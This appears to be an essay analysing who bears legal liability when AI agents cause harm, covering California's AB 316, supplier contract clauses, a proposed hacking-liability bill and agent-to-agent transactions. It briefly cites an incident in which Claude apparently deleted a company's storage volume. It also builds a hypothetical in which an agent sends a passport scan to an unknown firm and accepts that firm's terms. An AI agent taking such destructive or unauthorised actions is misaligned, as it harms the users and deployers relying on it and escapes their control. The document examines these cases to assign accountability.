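California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to model developers, agent builders and deployers.

The law doesn't make any of them liable. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. If one of PocketOS's car-rental customers had sued in California, PocketOS couldn't have argued that Claude decided by itself to delete the volume. It could have blamed Railway for not delaying the deletion, and Railway could have blamed PocketOS for leaving the token on the computer. The court would still have had to divide the loss between them.

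The law is still useful. If companies could defend themselves by arguing that an agent acted autonomously, each approval step they removed would make the agent more autonomous and so strengthen their defence.

### How contracts move the loss

Suppose an employer pays an agent builder 12,000 dollars a year. The agent sends payroll records to the wrong address, and the employees win 100,000 dollars in court. Whether the employer or the builder ends up paying depends on two common kinds of contract clause.

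A cap limits what one company can recover from another, often to one year's fees. If the employees sue the employer, the employer can recover at most 12,000 dollars from the builder and pays the other 88,000 itself, even if the builder was entirely at fault. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If the employer has promised to indemnify the builder and the employees sue the builder instead, the employer may have to pay all 100,000 dollars and the builder's legal fees. The employees didn't agree to either clause, so they can generally sue whichever company the law makes liable.

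Such clauses can repeat along the chain. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal buyers lets customers use Anthropic's models to power products they offer to their own customers. Those end customers then have a separate contract with the firm that built the product, and often none with Anthropic.

In November 2026, Dickinson Wright warned that one of the biggest builders of AI agents was making business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, but didn't name the company. The wording matches Meta's proposed Commercial Terms, under which customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks" of the AI features and their output (National Law Review, *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, 2026).

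Meta first planned to apply the terms from 30 October, then from 20 November. On 28 October it put them on hold for a consultation and left its existing terms in place, according to CNA's *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers' concerns*. Warnings that describe the clause as already binding are therefore premature. The delay doesn't show that customers defeated the clause, because publishers and advertisers mainly objected to what Meta could do with their content. The Rio Times' *What Meta’s New Terms Actually Say* (2026) reports that courts in Oslo and São Paulo suspended terms for publishers with the same worry.

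Other companies' terms put less sweeping duties on customers, though they also cover different products, so a line-by-line comparison would mislead.

| Terms | What the customer accepts | Where they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, proposed Commercial Terms | Sole responsibility for the AI features and their content | Business use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, if Meta adopts them |
| Meta, Business AI Terms | Indemnifies Meta for claims over the customer's use of a Business Agent; can't claim lost profits or indirect losses from Meta | Businesses that use Meta's agents to deal with their customers |
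| OpenAI, Business Hub terms | Gives up certain claims that arise from its Business Agent | Businesses that manage their presence in ChatGPT |
| Anthropic, school terms | Responsibility for all activity under its account; must tell users to check facts | Schools |
| Replit, terms of service | Sole responsibility for judging the AI's output before using it | People who build software with Replit's agent |

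OpenAI changed its clause within days of the launch. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reported that lawyers thought the original could restrict claims unrelated to the product, such as a publisher's copyright suit. After Digiday asked about the clause, OpenAI tied the release of claims to each business's own agent. One lawyer told Digiday that customers could still sue for damages, "even if not entirely practical".

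Anthropic's terms for schools make the customer responsible for what happens under its account. This is reasonable when someone steals a password or a pupil plays a prank, but less obviously fair when the model does something that nobody at the school requested. In its service-specific terms, Anthropic also disclaims responsibility for the cloud marketplaces through which other companies offer its models. A customer that buys Claude there may need to complain to two companies about one failure.

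According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, the terms of Replit, an agent builder, make users "solely responsible" for evaluating output before they use it, much as Meta's do. That duty is reasonable when a program writes a draft and waits, but it suits agents poorly because an agent may delete something or make a payment before the user can evaluate the action.

These clauses can be defended. A supplier that charges 20 dollars a month can't insure every business that uses its product, and only the customer knows whether the agent is sorting holiday photographs or running a hospital's payroll. Without a cap, the supplier would have to charge everyone for the riskiest uses or refuse to support those uses. The clauses are harder to justify when the harm comes from a fault that only the supplier could have fixed. National Law Review makes this point about Meta, which builds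 and controls the model, while the customer bears the consequences and has the least insight into how the model behaves.

Large customers can negotiate better terms, but Meta offered no such option and told businesses that disagreed to stop using its products commercially. A small shop whose customers all write to it on WhatsApp would probably accept almost any terms. Courts may refuse to enforce an unfair clause, but the shop would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out.

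### The AI Agent Accountability Act

While suppliers use contracts to move losses to their customers, two US senators want to make both sides answer for hacking. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions:

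- An operator would fall under the CFAA if it knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could go to court to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

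This would fill the gap left by the intent requirement in existing law. A company that tests its models for cyber skills and publishes the results can hardly deny knowing about those skills, so most disputes over developers would probably be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could protect itself by not testing.

The operator's side is less clear, because a program can't be reckless in the ordinary legal sense of knowingly taking a serious risk. Hawley's own explanation makes more sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote that users should be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that reading, a firm that gave an agent hacking tools and no sandbox could be liable, while a firm whose sandbox failed unexpectedly might not be.

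The bill is about hacking, so it wouldn't help with a mistaken payment or a discriminatory rejection. It might not cover the PocketOS incident either, because the agent used the company's own token on the company's own account. Agent builders such as Cursor fall between the model developer and the operator, so the bill's effect on them will depend on how broadly it defines a developer.

Congress hadn't passed Senator Josh Hawley's hacking bill as of 9 November 2026. Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI, and many of Hawley's fellow Republicans prefer a lighter approach. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that a Senate hearing the day before the announcement ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley also sponsored an earlier bill with Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products.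 *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, presents it as a way to let people sue when an AI system harms them. It would cover much more ordinary harm than the hacking bill.

### When one agent hires another

All of these laws still require someone to connect the harm to a company. Suppose the employee's expense agent needs a missing hotel invoice. It searches a public directory, finds an invoice-retrieval agent run by a small firm her employer has never heard of, and sends that agent a scan of her passport to prove who she is. The firm stores the scan carelessly, criminals copy it, and someone takes out a loan in her name.

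She could sue the small firm for negligence, but it may be abroad or have no money. To hold another company liable, she has to show that it should have foreseen this kind of harm. The model developer can foresee that agents will sometimes share too much, but that is true of every product built on its model. The agent builder knew that its agent could contact strangers, though not which ones. The employer knew that the passport scan was on the shared drive, but perhaps not that the agent could hire anybody. Each could have foreseen part of what happened, and each can argue that someone else was responsible for the important part.

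Causation is just as hard to prove. The same agent with the same request might have picked a different firm on another day, so rerunning the task doesn't show what would have happened if one company had chosen differently. The employee would also have to show that a missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. If she argues that the builder should have added an approval step, the builder can cite Anthropic's finding that few paid testers rejected a dangerous command. She would then have to persuade the court that she would have rejected the agent's action.

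Contracts may not help the employer recover what it has to pay her. The employer never signed anything with the small firm, but its agent may have accepted the firm's terms. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no human reviews the deal. Dickinson Wright writes that if a company's agent clicks "I agree", the company has probably agreed. The expense agent could therefore have accepted a clause that caps the small firm's liability at the price of one invoice.

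The agent builder could prevent much of this by limiting its agent to an approved list of firms, or by having it record which firm it chose, what it sent and which terms it accepted. The list would leave the agent fewer useful services to choose from. Keeping a record takes little effort, and without it the employee may never learn where her passport went.

### Divide the loss by choices, or make one company pay first?

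One way to divide the loss is by the decisions each party controlled. In the passport case, a court would ask who let the agent contact strangers, who gave it access to the scan and who stored the scan badly. A company would pay for the defaults it set but not for decisions it had no power over.

When a court bases liability on what each company decided, each has a reason to fix its own part. Railway could avoid paying for future deletions by adding a delay, and PocketOS could do so by moving its token. This approach also protects small deployers from paying for harm caused by a model they can't inspect, and it works for companies that hold several roles because liability doesn't depend on what a company calls itself.

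The drawback is that finding out who was at fault would be expensive. The claimant would have to reconstruct decisions made at perhaps five companies, each with its own lawyers and a reason to blame the others. Much of the evidence would be in private logs, if anyone kept them. Few people would do that over a lost hotel refund. Even with complete records, a court would struggle to decide what percentage of the blame each company bears in a case like PocketOS's.

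The alternative is to make one company pay the injured person first and let it recover what it can from the others. *Moffatt* works roughly this way for the deployer, and the Product Liability Directive does something similar for manufacturers. The claimant gets an answer quickly, without needing to understand the supply chain. The company that pays is also likely to question its suppliers more closely before it buys.

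It matters which company pays first, though. A deployer is easy to identify and knows the setting, but it may be a three-person firm with no influence over its suppliers. If their contracts cap what it can recover from them, it bears the rest of the loss itself, and the suppliers have little reason to improve. An agent builder can spread the cost over all its customers and change the defaults for everyone, but it would also have to pay for harm from uses it never expected. Model developers have the most money, but making them pay first would let careless deployers off lightly, and it would be hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers don't know who is using them.

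The two approaches can be combined, because the injured person needs someone to pay and the companies need to know which of them should have acted differently. Reed and colleagues propose something similar for regulated industries, starting with the business that uses the agent and then looking at its suppliers.

When an agent deals with the public, it seems best for the deployer to pay first, with the builder equally liable for harm caused by its own defaults. The deployer should then be able to recover the money from whichever supplier made the decision that caused the loss. For that to work, suppliers would have to keep usable logs, and courts or legislators would have to stop them from capping their liability for choices that only they could make. Prices would probably rise for small customers, but those customers already bear the risk under many of today's contracts and may not know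 it until something goes wrong.
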